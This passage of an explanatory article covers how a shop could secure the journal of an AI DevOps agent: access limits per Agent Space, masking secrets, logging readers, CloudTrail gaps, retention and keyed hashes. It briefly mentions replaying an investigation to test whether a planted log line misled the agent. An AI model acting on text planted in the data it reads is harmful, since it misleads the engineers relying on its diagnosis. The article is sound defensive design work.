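The shop should check a reader's organisation, their role and the investigation every time someone opens a record or connects to a live stream. AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* says that investigation data in one Agent Space isn't visible from another, so checkout's investigations are kept apart from payroll's if each has its own Agent Space. Within an Agent Space, the shop can limit who has the "aidevops:ListJournalRecords" permission. Someone who may not read checkout's logs shouldn't be able to read their contents in the journal. The warehouse trainee could see the diagnosis and the proposal, but not the results in record 2.

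#### Masking before writing

Secrets can still reach the journal when the logs are masked. The agent may receive a password in a program's configuration or an error message, or a developer may paste a token into the chat. The program that writes the journal should therefore mask the whole entry, including commands, tool results and the model's reasoning, before storing or streaming it. In Enclave's test, this could have removed the deployment credentials from the stream if the detector had recognised them.

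#### A log of its readers

Hagenah wants companies to know who connected to the agent, which conversations they opened, which commands ran and what they returned, and to be able to export those logs to their own security system. The shop should record when each live-stream connection starts and ends, because one connection can deliver thousands of events without a further request. This second log needs only names, times and investigation numbers. If it also contained the results, it would need the same protection as the journal.

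AWS customers should test whether CloudTrail logs reads of the journal, because AWS's documentation is unclear. The security page says that CloudTrail automatically captures all calls to DevOps Agent, but AWS also lists activity on Agent Spaces among the data events, which a trail leaves out by default. An administrator can open a test investigation's journal and then check the trail for an entry.

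#### How long to keep it

The record has to last long enough for somebody to discover a problem. Salesloft's intruders had access to its GitHub account from March, but customers learned of the theft only in August, so records from March kept for 30 days would have been gone. CloudTrail's built-in event history contains only management events and lasts 90 days, which would be enough for Ana's question in September but not in December. The shop could keep the short records for a year and delete the full results much sooner.

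### Full results or hashes

With the full results, the shop could search record 2 for Ana's details. If masking had replaced her address with a keyed hash, someone with the key could compute the hash and search for that. The shop could also replay the investigation to test whether a planted line had influenced the agent.

The full results stored in the agent's journal are a second copy of sensitive data, usually with less protection than the original. Masking reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the detector misses about four sensitive values in each half-hour log search, the stored results of 100 searches contain roughly 400 unmasked values. These values remain in the journal after the log platform has deleted the original lines.

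Storing a hash with a reference to the source avoids the second copy. To answer Ana, the shop would repeat the search, apply the same masking and compare the new hash with 9e41…. If the hashes matched, the new result would be what the agent received. A mismatch could come from a single log line that arrived late, a new masking rule or a different order of lines, and the shop couldn't tell which from the hash. After the source deletes the lines, the shop could prove almost nothing about their contents from the hash.

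The hash should be keyed, because a plain hash of a short result, such as a count of open connections that falls between 0 and 500, is as easy to reverse by guessing as a plain hash of a phone number.

| What the shop stores | Can it show what the agent read? | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full, unmasked results | Yes | Everything the agent read |
| Full, masked results | Yes, except for the hidden values | Whatever masking missed |
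| Only the lines cited as evidence | In part | A few lines |
| Keyed hash and reference | Only while the source still has identical data | Queries and times |

Storing only the lines the agent cites may leave out a line that misled it. Keeping the masked results is probably worth the risk for the first few weeks, when engineers are most likely to question a diagnosis. The shop could encrypt each investigation's results with a separate key and delete the key after 30 days. The results would then be unreadable even in write-once storage, and the chain could still be verified because the records contain only the results' hashes.
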